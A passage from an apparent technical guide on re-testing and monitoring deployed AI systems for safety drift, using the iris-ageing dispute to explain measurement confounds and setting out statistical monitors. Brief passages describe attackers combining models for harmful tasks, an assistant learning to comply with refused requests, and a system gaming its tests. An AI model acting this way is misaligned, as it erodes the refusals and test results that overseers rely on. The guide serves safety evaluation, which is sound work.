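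Some obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The baseline for a team should therefore record each agent's role, and evaluators should retest the team when roles change, even if every agent keeps the same model.

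### Better scaffolding can increase dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability result shows what a model achieved with the scaffolding the evaluator used. Someone may later build better scaffolding for the same snapshot, and the developer may not know about it.

Working in a team can make a model more capable of harm as well as less careful. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yuxuan Zhu and co-authors, in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws substantially more often than single agents did. They also cite work by Erik Jones and co-authors (2025) showing that attackers can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model completes reliably alone. Testing each model separately would miss that risk. The models studied are now old, so current models may not show gains of the same size.

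Commercial scaffolding improves too. OpenAI updated the software around Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra, and with both changes the product completed a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The combined figure doesn't show how much faster the older model would be with the new software. An evaluator could find out by running the old snapshot in it.

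Gringras notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use scaffolding in their dangerous-capability tests. This makes the results more realistic, but only for the scaffolding available at the time. When better scaffolding appears, the evaluator should repeat the tests on every snapshot still in service, starting with those closest to a danger threshold.

### Systems that learn while people use them

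All these changes leave the model's weights fixed, so an evaluator can test the same snapshot in the new software. Continual learning would remove that option, because the weights would change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes continual learning from memory. A developer can delete a stored document that causes harmful answers, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

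The initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns to comply when people object. Its refusals no longer match the original test results, even though nobody attacked it or released a new version.

Learning can also erase abilities a model already had. In a small experiment by Henry, a language model trained on its own correct answers to scheduling problems went from solving 66.7% of one type of problem to solving none. The experiment used one training run and a handful of problems of each type, and it measured a skill rather than a safety behaviour. But refusals depend on the same weights as skills, so further training could erase them too.

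A developer could save a copy of a learning system every night and test it, but by the time the results arrived, users would be talking to a later version. Testing the live system is risky because it might learn to do better on the tests without becoming safer.

The initiative suggests re-testing a system automatically once it has changed by a set amount from its evaluated state, logging what it learns, and keeping safety behaviours in a part that doesn't change. None of these methods is fully developed. The re-testing threshold could also miss a single update that misaligns a model, as in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. In January 2026, the initiative judged that frontier models did not yet use continual learning at scale.

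### Which tests to repeat

Few developers can repeat every test after every change. The table gives a starting point for each kind.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or review instructions | The same words can help one model and harm another | Propensity tests for both harmful answers and needless refusals |
| New tool or wider permissions | Text that was only advice can become an action | Capability tests with the tool, and whole tasks in an isolated environment where the agent could misuse it |
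| Memory | Earlier work affects later answers | Tests that start from realistic notes and histories, including mistaken ones |
| Splitting a task into separate calls | Some calls may lack information they need | A log of what each call receives, then harmful requests through the full system |
| A team of agents, or new roles within one | Nobody may take responsibility for the whole result | Complete projects, compared with a single agent running the same model |
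| Longer running time | More steps give more chances of harm | Full-length runs, counting harm per task instead of per answer |
| A different model in the same scaffolding | Effects of scaffolding vary widely between models | All propensity and capability tests in the new combination |
| Better scaffolding, from the developer or anyone else | The model may be able to do more than the record shows | Dangerous-capability tests on every snapshot still in service |
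| Weights that update during use | No fixed snapshot matches what users receive | Frequent tests of saved copies, with a limit on change between them |

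## Separate a change in the system from a change in the measurement

When a repeated test gives a worse result, the system may have got worse or the test may have changed. A new grader, a reworded prompt or different software for running the test can change the score even if the system is unchanged. Two groups of biometrics researchers had a long public argument about this problem when they disagreed about whether irises age.

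### A rise of 153% in three years

Iris-recognition software encodes the pattern of the iris, the coloured part of the eye, as a string of bits. It compares two irises by their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ, so a lower number means a better match. Researchers long assumed that people would need to enrol only once. John Daugman, who developed a widely used iris-recognition method, described iris texture in a 1994 patent as "essentially immutable over a person's life".

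Samuel Fenker and Kevin Bowyer of the University of Notre Dame tested this assumption using iris images they collected from 322 people with one model of camera between spring 2008 and spring 2011 (Nextgov, *Scientists question accuracy of iris scanners over time*, 2012). *Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics* (Fenker and Bowyer, 2012) compared pairs of images taken about a month apart with pairs taken one, two and three years apart. The match threshold was set to accept one stranger in two million. After three years the false non-match rate was 153% higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 307%.

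Many news stories repeated the 153% increase without the two error rates behind it. *IREX VI* (Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, 2013), NIST's report on iris ageing, states that the false rejection rate rose from nearly 10% to nearly 25%, and that the three-year comparisons involved only 32 people. A system that rejects almost one in ten genuine comparisons within weeks also has a problem that ageing can't explain.

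Bowyer's SPIE article, *Accuracy of iris recognition systems degrades with increase in elapsed time*, cites a similar result from Clarkson and West Virginia universities, where a study found a false non-match rate of 2.5% within six months and 6.7% after more than two years. Bowyer wrote that nobody understood the cause. Changes in pupil size might contribute, but Notre Dame's analyses suggested they were not the main factor.

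### NIST's estimate from border crossings

Tabassi and colleagues used a much larger source, the logs of NEXUS, a Canadian programme that lets enrolled travellers identify themselves by iris at the border. The logs held 5.7 million scores from about 350,000 people, but no images. The researchers fitted a separate line to each eye's scores, as in the mugshot and fingerprint studies, and added terms for how far the pupil was open.

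Their best estimate came from 7,876 eyes with at least 40 recorded matches over at least four years. (The report's summary calls these 7,876 people, but its results table counts eyes.) On average, the Hamming distance rose by 8 in 10 million a day. Other influences on the score were far larger:

| Influence | Change in Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Ten years of ageing, best estimate | 0.003 |
| Ten years of ageing, people enrolled on an older camera | 0.011 |
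| Using the system rarely instead of often | 0.02 |
| Ordinary variation between one person's visits (one standard deviation) | 0.04 |
| Enrolling on the older camera instead of the newer one | 0.05 |

The average eye in the main group started at about 0.13, and the threshold was about 0.27. Dividing the margin by the slope gives almost 500 years to failure. The same calculation gives about 90 years for people enrolled on the older camera, whose scores started higher and worsened faster. Tabassi and colleagues could not explain why the two rates differed. The 0.05 isn't purely an effect of the camera, because people enrolled on the older one later had to use the newer one without training.

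Even with an average this small, a few people's irises could still be changing quickly, so the researchers tested whether each eye's later scores were worse than its earlier ones. About 1.1% of the eyes enrolled on the newer camera showed a significant worsening at the 1% level, which is roughly what chance would produce. Scores for a few eyes did worsen steeply, and the researchers suggest eye disease, surgery and changes of contact lenses among the possible causes.

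### Smaller pupils in 2010

NIST also ran eight newer matchers on Notre Dame's own images and found the same rise in errors. But pairs of images from 2008 and 2009 matched almost as well as pairs from the same spring, while pairs from 2009 and 2010 matched about as poorly as pairs from 2008 and 2010. Steady ageing would have raised errors by a similar amount in each one-year gap, so something had probably changed between the 2009 and 2010 sessions.

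People's pupils were generally smaller in 2010. A wide pupil squeezes the iris into a narrower ring, and the software corrects for this imperfectly, so two images of an unchanged iris match badly if the pupil was wide in one and narrow in the other. When Tabassi and colleagues estimated this effect for each eye and subtracted it from the scores, most of the apparent ageing disappeared.

Notre Dame had tried to control for pupil size by discarding image pairs whose dilation (the pupil's radius divided by the iris's) differed by more than 0.1. NIST found this rule too loose to matter, since it removed only 65 of the 2,097 images used in the two-year comparisons.

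NIST's explanation is also incomplete. NIST could not study the 2011 images for legal reasons, so its analysis covers Notre Dame's two-year rise of 82% but not the 153% rise. The correction worked less well on an earlier Notre Dame collection. It may also have removed some of the real ageing, because the researchers estimated the effect of pupil size without allowing for elapsed time, and pupil size had changed as time passed.

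### Missing failures and other objections

Bowyer and Estefan Ortiz replied in December 2013. They objected first that NIST had counted only irreversible changes to the eye, while Notre Dame had followed the broader ISO/IEC definition. The University of Notre Dame conceded in a statement that both results could therefore be correct. Bowyer and Ortiz also alleged three errors in the analysis, and Bowyer, in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, called on NIST to withdraw the report and redo it.

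One alleged error was the use of truncated data, which lacks every value beyond some limit. NEXUS recorded only successful matches. Suppose an iris gives distances of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 in one year and 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 several years later. The average has risen by 0.04. But 0.28 is above the threshold for a match, so it isn't recorded, and the average of the remaining two has risen by only 0.03. As the iris ages, more of its worst scores go unrecorded, which makes ageing look slower than it is.

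Repeated attempts could have the same effect. Travellers who failed could try again, and they probably opened their eyes wider or stood more carefully the next time. The log then contained a good score but no record of the earlier failures.

The third objection was that the effects of pupil size and time can be hard to separate. If pupils shrink as the years pass, a regression may attribute some of the ageing to pupil size. In Bowyer's example, the fitted line rose by 0.000035 a day when time was the only variable and by 0.000014 once pupil size was included. The example supports both sides, because allowing for pupil size removed 60% of the apparent ageing, as NIST's explanation would predict, but left a rise about 18 times NIST's border estimate.

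NIST's answer came in 2015. Grother, Matey and Quinn, in a reply also titled *IREX VI*, rejected all the criticisms:

- **Truncation:** By Notre Dame's own figures, cutting off scores above 0.27 lowered the estimated rate by about 15%. A correction that size would be smaller than the uncertainty NIST had already stated.
- **Repeated attempts:** An iris that matches on the second try is still recognisable. If it were ageing, its successful scores would get worse too.
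- **Pupil size:** In the border data, dilation fell by only 0.014 a decade but varied by 0.047 between one person's visits, so it hardly tracked time at all. Leaving it out of the model brought the estimated ageing rate down to about zero, so including it had not hidden any ageing.

The answer on pupil size is the strongest because it comes from a direct check of the disputed data. The 15% comes from a different collection, and Grother and colleagues knew of no method for correcting truncation in their kind of model. Their argument about repeated attempts works for gradual ageing, but a person whose iris suddenly became unreadable would stop appearing in the log.

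Researchers at Notre Dame showed that false rejections increased in their collection, but not that irises had changed. The increase counts as template ageing under the ISO/IEC definition, whatever its cause. Researchers at NIST showed that the average adult's iris changes too slowly to matter over the life of a passport, and that pupil size explains much of the two-year rise found at Notre Dame. They could not determine how often a border gate will reject people ten years after they enrol, because the logs contain no rejections.

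Later work did not rule out a smaller effect. A 2016 study by Heinz Hofbauer and co-authors followed 47 people over four years and corrected for pupil size in two ways. Matching still got worse between years, according to *Biometric Permanence* by Harvey, Campbell and colleagues. Ortiz and Bowyer did their own analysis of NEXUS data and found that season, location and lighting were all confounded with time. Identity Week's *iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016) reports their view that naming any single cause would be speculative.

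### Follow the same people, or the same questions

Much of the 2015 exchange was about statistics. Grother and colleagues objected that Notre Dame had fitted one line to everyone's scores, which can get the direction of change wrong. Suppose one traveller scores 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 in years one to three and then stops travelling, and another scores 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in years four to six. Both travellers' scores rise by 0.01 a year, which means their irises are matching less well. But a single line through all six scores falls by about 0.023 a year, which wrongly suggests that matching is improving.

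In an AI evaluation, the test items correspond to the travellers. If a developer retires 200 hard questions and adds 200 easy ones, the average score can improve even if the system does worse on every question that appears in both versions. The evaluator should compare the system's results on each retained item over time and report results on new items separately.

Following individuals doesn't protect against a change that affects everyone's scores at once. If the laboratory lights are brighter one spring, all the scores shift together.

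### Cancel the bias of a single visit

John Harvey and colleagues devised the matched-delta method for that problem. At every visit, they take a new template and a new sample from each person, so two visits give four comparisons. In the invented example below, a higher score means a better match. A same-day comparison scores 100 in good conditions, and ageing takes 6 points off both comparisons between visits. Dry skin at the second visit takes 8 points off every comparison that uses a sample from that visit.

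| | Sample from first visit | Sample from second visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Template from first visit** | 100 | 86 |
| **Template from second visit** | 94 | 92 |

Someone who compared the first template with both samples would see a fall from 100 to 86 and blame ageing for all 14 points. The matched-delta method averages the two comparisons across time and subtracts the average of the two same-day comparisons:

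change = ½ · [(86 + 94) − (100 + 92)] = −6

Each visit's samples and templates appear once on each side of the subtraction, so anything that shifts all of them equally cancels out. In simulations with such shifts, Harvey and colleagues found that the simple calculation gave erratic results, while theirs was far less affected.

In *Characterization of biometric template aging*, Harvey, Campbell and Adler applied the method to fingerprints collected in four rounds between 2006 and 2013. About 200 people took part in each round, and more than 70 took part in all four. After seven years, they found ageing on eight of the ten devices. On the worst device, the share of genuine comparisons accepted at a fixed false match rate fell to 92.4% of its original level. The other two devices separated genuine from false matches so well that the study may have been too small to detect any ageing.

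The method assumes that an old template and a new sample match as well as a new template and an old sample. It also assumes that each visit's bias adds the same amount whatever the conditions at the other visit. Pupil size breaks the second assumption. If pupils are wide at one visit and narrow at the next, both same-day comparisons match well and both comparisons across time match poorly, as they would if the iris had aged. The matched-delta method would therefore not have settled the iris dispute. Only controlling the light, or measuring pupil size and correcting for it, could do that.

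### Four classes of cause

Tabassi and colleagues sort the causes of changing scores into four classes, based on whom they affect and whether anyone can fix them. Each class has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Class | Cause | Biometric example | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The equipment or surroundings; the operator can fix it | Dirt on a fingerprint scanner | A new grader marks every system more strictly |
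| B | One person's temporary condition or behaviour | A half-closed eyelid | A server error cuts off some of one system's answers, and a rerun restores them |
| C | A lasting condition of one person that leaves the trait itself unchanged; only a redesign helps | Tremor from Parkinson's disease, which blurs the image | A new model reasons at greater length and exceeds the test's word limit |
| D | A lasting change in the trait itself | A change in iris texture | Further training makes a model help with requests it used to refuse |

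NIST wanted to measure only class D, while Notre Dame's error rates could include all four classes. A safety evaluator is also most interested in class D, but can't assume that the other classes are harmless. If the product has the same word limit as the test, for example, users get cut-off answers too.

### Test both systems with both versions of the test

AI developers can run an old model snapshot again, which gives evaluators an advantage over iris researchers, who cannot re-examine a person's eye as it was in 2008. An anchor run repeats an old test on an old snapshot to show whether the measurement has changed.

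Suppose a system gave safe answers to 90% of test items in March. By September the developer has a new system and also a new test harness, meaning the software that presents the items, collects the answers and grades them. The new system scores 80% on the new harness. To find out where the ten points went, the developer runs both systems on both harnesses:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
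| **Old system** | 90% | 82% |
| **New system** | 88% | 80% |

The new harness lowers the score by 8 points in either row, and the new system lowers it by 2 points in either column. The change in measurement therefore accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost.

The developer should rerun the old system on the old harness instead of copying the 90% from March. If the rerun gives 86%, something the record doesn't cover has changed, such as a grader called by an alias or the host that serves the snapshot. The developer should find the cause before interpreting the other three results.

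The two-point drop attributed to the system could also be due to chance. If each run uses a different set of 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 90% and 88% is about 2 ± 2.7 points, so the system may not have changed. Using the same 1,000 items in both runs can narrow the interval. If 40 items go from safe to unsafe and 20 go the other way, the interval is about 2 ± 1.5 points, which excludes zero and suggests that the decline is real.

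Attributing eight points of the drop to the measurement doesn't make the new system acceptable. If the new harness is more accurate, 80% is the better estimate of how the new system behaves, and 90% overstated the old system's safety. A developer who would withdraw a system scoring below 85% now has to reconsider both systems.

### Find which part of the test moved

The developer can often separate the effects of a harness's different parts easily. If the answers from March are still on file, the new grader can label them without any new calls to the model. Suppose it marks 85% of them safe, where the old grader marked 90%. Five of the eight points then come from the grader, and the other three from whatever else changed, such as the prompts or the settings. NIST did much the same when it ran newer matchers on Notre Dame's stored images. It could not do this with the border data, because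 NEXUS had supplied scores without images.

Regrading shows that two graders disagree, but not which is right. People have to label a sample of the disputed answers to find that out, preferably without knowing which grader gave which grade. They should also check some answers on which the graders agree, since both can make the same mistake.

A changed measurement can also hide a real decline. Bowyer warned that upgrades to matching software could mask template ageing in working systems. Similarly, if a new system is 6 points less safe and a new grader is 6 points more lenient, the reported score stays at 90%. An evaluator should make anchor runs after any change to the harness, even when the score looks stable.

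An evaluator can't measure the effect of a new answer format from stored answers, because the model might have answered differently in that format. The evaluator has to run the old snapshot again with only the format changed. The format effect was large in Gringras's scaffolding study.

An AI company's records are truncated much like the border logs if it keeps only the answers that passed its safety filter. The model could produce harmful answers more and more often, and the records would look clean as long as the filter caught them. When a harness retries failed requests until it gets a usable answer, the retries are like a traveller's second and third attempts. The evaluator should store every attempt with its number, and count blocked answers, refusals and errors separately.

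The NEXUS operator also lowered its threshold from about 0.28 to 0.27 as more people enrolled, so the early records contained scores above 0.27 that the later ones could not. Tabassi and colleagues removed all of those scores so that at least the same cutoff applied throughout. Similarly, an evaluator whose new harness rejects answers over a certain length can apply that limit to the old answers before comparing the two sets.

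### When the two changes interact

In the example, the new harness cost both systems 8 points. Now suppose that the new system had scored 70% on the new harness instead of 80%. The new system would then look 2 points worse on the old harness and 12 points worse on the new one. This is an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two columns:

interaction = (82 − 70) − (90 − 88) = 10 points

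When the changes to the system and the measurement interact, the evaluator cannot divide the 20 lost points between them. The evaluator should report all four results and examine the test items that account for the gap. The new harness may give the model tools that only the new system can misuse, in which case the extra failures are real and the old harness couldn't detect them. Or the new grader may misread the new system's style of refusing, in which case the extra failures are grading errors. If both harnesses are sound, the result from the one closer to the deployed system should guide the decision.

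### When the old snapshot is gone

A provider may retire the old snapshot before anyone has tested it with the new harness. The 82% in the table is then impossible to obtain. The developer can still run the new system on both harnesses and estimate the missing result:

old system on new harness ≈ 90 + 80 − 88 = 82%

This calculation assumes no interaction, and nobody can check that without the missing run. In the case with the interaction, it would give 90 + 70 − 88 = 72%, ten points below the true figure. The 90% also has to come from the March record, because that run can't be repeated either.

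If the old grader is also gone, the developer can't run the old harness. The March result of 90% and the September result of 80% could differ because the system changed or because the measurement did, and the two results alone don't show which. If the developer stored the March answers, scoring them with the new grader shows how much of the difference comes from the change of grader.

An open-weight model whose weights the evaluator keeps can serve as a partial substitute. The evaluator runs it on every version of the harness from the start, using the same hardware and settings, so any change in its score beyond chance must come from the measurement. But a harness that lowers this model's score by 8 points might lower the score of the developer's own system by 3 or 15, so the substitute can show that the measurement has changed, but not exactly how much it changed for that system. It is better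 to run the old snapshot on the new harness while the provider still offers it, and to keep every answer.

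## Monitor for drift between evaluations

Between anchor runs and full evaluations, a developer can monitor what people send to the system, how it answers a fixed set of prompts, and how often a grader finds bad behaviour in real conversations. Monitoring inputs takes little effort but gives no direct evidence about safety. How often the grader finds bad behaviour is the most direct measure of safety of the three, but serious failures are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes a great many conversations.

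### What people send

Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a monitor that Microsoft runs in an office suite with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules stop the engineers from reading conversations. Instead, software inside the protected system describes each conversation along 21 dimensions, such as the user's purpose, the tone and the length of the request, and only these labels leave it. For each dimension, the monitor compares real use with the test set by calculating the Jensen–Shannon distance:

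*d* = √[½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *o*ᵢ log₂(*o*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of real conversations in category *i*, *o*ᵢ is the share of test items in it, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose a test set has 46% work, 19% coursework and 35% personal conversations, and real use has moved to 46%, 12% and 42%. The distance is 0.09. To show whether that is a lot, Levit and colleagues shuffle the test set's shares among the categories many times and calculate:

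alignment = 1 − *d* ÷ (average distance after shuffling)

Shuffling these three shares gives an average distance of 0.24, so the alignment is about 0.63. Levit and colleagues rate alignment above two-thirds as good and below one-third as bad. They then average the 21 scores, giving more weight to dimensions that experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat one another.

Inputs can change without affecting safety. The hypothetical assistant failed mostly in personal conversations, so the shift from coursework to personal use raised its failure rate from 4.85 to 5.62 in 1,000. If the same seven percentage points had moved from coursework to work instead, the distance would have been almost identical (0.087), but the failure rate would have stayed at 4.85 in 1,000.

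Safety can also change when the inputs look the same. An update to the model can do this, and so can a change in the world. If a regulator withdraws a medicine, a chatbot that recommended it yesterday gives an unsafe answer today to the same question in the same words. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, call this concept drift. They report the views of an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, which separates three kinds of drift. With *X* for the inputs and *y* for the correct answer:

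- **Covariate drift:** P(*X*) changes, for example because patients are older.
- **Target drift:** P(*y*) changes, for example because a disease becomes more common.
- **Concept drift:** P(*y* | *X*) changes, for example because doctors adopt new criteria for a diagnosis.

Measuring the distance between input distributions can detect only covariate drift, and only in the features measured. In one case that Rotalinti and colleagues describe, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images. An unchanged AI model then recalled three times as many women for further checks. A monitor that compared pixel brightness might have detected the change in the images, but one that compared only patients' ages would not have.

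There is some evidence that shifts in ordinary chatbot use affect performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) trained small language models on WildChat prompts from one period, region or group of users, then tested them on prompts from another. A judge compared their answers with those of models trained on prompts from the setting being tested. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users. For shifts over time, larger changes in the prompts were associated with larger losses. The percentages count lost comparisons, not how far quality fell, and the study did not measure safety. Models trained on a much wider range of prompts may be less affected.

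Commercial monitoring tools mostly use two other measures of distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Population Stability Index, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). The choice of measure matters less than the limit they share, which is that detecting drift "does not establish its cause or downstream consequence" (*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 2026). An input alarm is a reason to look at the new conversations and check whether the test set covers them.

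### How the system answers the same prompts

Repeating a fixed set of prompts removes changes in use from the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the items whose result flipped. If *b* items went from acceptable to unacceptable and *c* went the other way, then:

p-value = the chance of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin

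The hypothetical support assistant went from 4 harmful answers in 1,000 to 7. If three items got worse and none improved, the p-value is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. If seven got worse and four improved, it is 27%. Neither is good evidence of a change. If none improved, at least five items would have to get worse for the p-value to fall below 5%.

A rise of 3 in 1,000 therefore needs a bigger test. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of δ with a one-sided 5% test, the approximate number of items is:

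*N* = 6.2 × (share of items that flip) ÷ δ²

If 1.3% of items flip, this comes to about 9,000.

The 1.3% is realistic for a system that hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with the same command and the randomness turned off, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Tiny rounding differences can change an answer. Different hardware or serving software raised the share to as much as 2.8%, but the total score did not get significantly worse. Counting flips is therefore a poor way to detect lost accuracy. Two compressed versions of the model each had about 9% of their scores flip, but only one lost accuracy.

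Kübler and colleagues conclude that their method can detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points, which they found in a larger model, but that result was borderline. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and counted a loss as detected if any of the three was below 5%. By their calculation, this rule could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

They also suggest saving money by dropping items that never flip. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions gave the same result in all ten trial runs, and removing them kept more than 85% of the flips that compression caused. This is sensible for finding small losses of accuracy, but risky for safety evaluations. If somebody switches off a filter, the system could start answering requests it had always refused, and a test that had dropped those requests would miss the change.

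An alarm on fixed prompts shows that the system or the measurement has changed for those prompts. Users may not have encountered the change, since they may rarely ask anything similar. Even without an alarm, the system could still be failing at uses that are newer than the test.

### How many real conversations it takes

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a substantial drop in performance should trigger a warning, but harmless changes should not. For a chatbot, this means grading a sample of real conversations and tracking the failure rate.

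If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns (a turn is one answer from the system), a developer can test whether the rate has doubled by grading 90,000 turns. These should contain about 9 failures at the old rate and about 18 at the doubled rate. If the developer raises an alarm at 15 or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% and the chance of catching a real doubling is about 80%.

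This assumes that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If it also comes from a sample, chance affects both numbers, and the developer needs about 180,000 graded turns in each period. Smaller changes and rarer failures need more:

| Old rate per 100,000 | Change to detect | Graded turns, old rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Doubling | 90,000 |
| 10 | Rise of half | 300,000 |
| 1 | Doubling | 900,000 |

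How long this takes depends on how many turns the developer grades each day. Williams and colleagues' GPT-5.4 sample had about 50,000 conversations a day, with one graded turn in each, so collecting 90,000 graded turns would take less than two days. Their GPT-5.2 sample had fewer than 4,000 conversations a day, so collecting that many would take more than three weeks.

A sample with no failures does not rule out a low failure rate. If the true failure rate per turn is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean turns, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers ten million messages a day would produce about 300 failures daily.

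### Testing every week

A one-sided 5% test gives a false alarm one time in twenty. If a developer repeats it on new data every week for a year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A developer who tracks 20 behaviours, as Williams and colleagues did, would get about one false alarm a week, and people soon learn to ignore alarms that are false so often.

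One remedy is a CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum), which adds up the excess over several weeks:

*S*(this week) = max(0, *S*(last week) + failures this week − *k*)

The allowance *k* lies between the normal weekly count of failures and the count the developer wants to detect. The best value for distinguishing 10 failures a week from 20 is (20 − 10) ÷ ln(20/10), or 14.4. The alarm goes off when *S* passes a limit, here 10. In this invented example, the developer grades 100,000 turns a week and the true failure rate doubles at the start of week 5.

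| Week | Failures | *S* | CUSUM alarm | Alarm from a separate 5% test each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | No | No |
| 3 | 16 | 1.6 | No | Yes (false) |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | No | No |
| 5 | 18 | 3.6 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 21 | 10.2 | Yes | Yes |

The CUSUM chart flagged the doubling a week later than the separate tests did, but it did not flag the chance peak in week 3. With this limit, false alarms are on average at least 1,024 weeks apart.

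That figure assumes that failures are independent and that the normal rate is steady, but neither is true of real conversations. One user who sends the same harmful request 15 times could set off the alarm alone, so it is safer to count each user once. Failure rates also varied a good deal from week to week within OpenAI's deployments. A developer should use several months of past data to set the limit instead of the formula.

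A CUSUM chart also needs a known baseline and a chosen size of change. Confidence sequences need neither. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as each batch of data arrives, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The developer can check it as often as they like without raising the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method sets off the alarm when:

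*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε

*L*ₜ is the lower limit for the average failure rate since deployment, *U*₀ is the upper limit for the baseline rate, and ε is the increase the developer will tolerate. If the two limits are wrong with probability at most 5% and 20%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25%.

This guarantee can require a very large sample when failures are rare. The simplest formula for the baseline's upper limit adds √(ln(1/0.05) ÷ (2*n*)) to the measured rate. With 180,000 graded turns, that adds 288 per 100,000 to a measured rate of 10 per 100,000. Reducing the addition to 10 per 100,000 would take about 150 million turns. The margin is so wide because the formula allows for the most variable data possible, and rare failures vary much less. A developer who monitors rare harms needs one of the tighter formulas available.

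Averaging over the whole deployment also delays the alarm. If a system fails at a rate of 10 for 40 weeks and the rate then rises to 30, the average since deployment takes another 40 weeks to reach 20. The developer can avoid this by restarting the average regularly, but must then divide the allowed false alarms among the restarts.

Monitoring detects large changes sooner. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) find that their method's expected detection delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

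### Errors by the grader

Nobody can read 90,000 turns, so developers use a model as the grader. Even a grader that catches every real failure and wrongly flags only 1 harmless turn in 1,000 would produce about 100 false flags in 100,000 turns, on top of the 10 real failures. If the real failure rate doubles, the total rises only 9%, from 110 to 120, and detecting that rise takes about 700,000 turns instead of 90,000. If the grader's false-flag rate drifts from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000, the total also rises by about 10, even though the system hasn't changed.

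Having people check the flagged turns solves most of this problem, since there are only 110 in every 100,000, but it doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged turns hardly helps. Even if 3,000 of them turn out to be clean, the rate of missed failures could still be 100 in 100,000, ten times the rate the developer is trying to track. The developer can check for misses better by inserting known failures among the turns and counting how many the grader catches, though this tests only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include.

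Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build a correction into the sequential test. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

rate = (grader's rate on unchecked turns) + (human rate − grader's rate, both on the turns that people checked)

The second term removes the grader's average error however bad the grader is, and a good grader makes the estimate more precise. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model answering exam questions, using one correct label and 15 labels from another model at each step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the correction and about step 530 with the correct labels alone. A stronger labelling model made a bigger difference, bringing the alarm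 forward from step 509 to step 450 in the improved version of the method.

Even the shortest of these delays is 170 steps, on a task where mistakes are common and with a 25% chance of a false alarm allowed. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, human checks of 1,000 random turns would find, on average, one false flag and 0.1 real failures, which is far too few to correct anything. People should mostly check flagged turns, and the calculation should account for this non-random selection.

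### Reading the signals together

Each signal is easier to interpret alongside the other two. These are the likeliest explanations, and a developer still has to confirm them.

| Inputs | Fixed prompts | Graded rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | People use the system differently, with no effect on safety so far |
| Changed | Same | Worse | People have moved to uses where the system does badly |
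| Same | Worse | Worse | The system has changed |
| Same | Worse | Same | The system has changed where users rarely go, or the graded sample is too small |
| Same | Same | Worse | The change lies outside both the prompts and the input categories, or the grader has changed |

### How long detection takes in practice

Published accounts of detection times are rare, and most concern quality rather than safety. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers three changes to its coding product in spring 2026.

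| Change | In place | Days until reversed or fixed | How it got past testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Tests showed only a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | A bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Several weeks of tests found no loss; a broader set later found a 3% drop |

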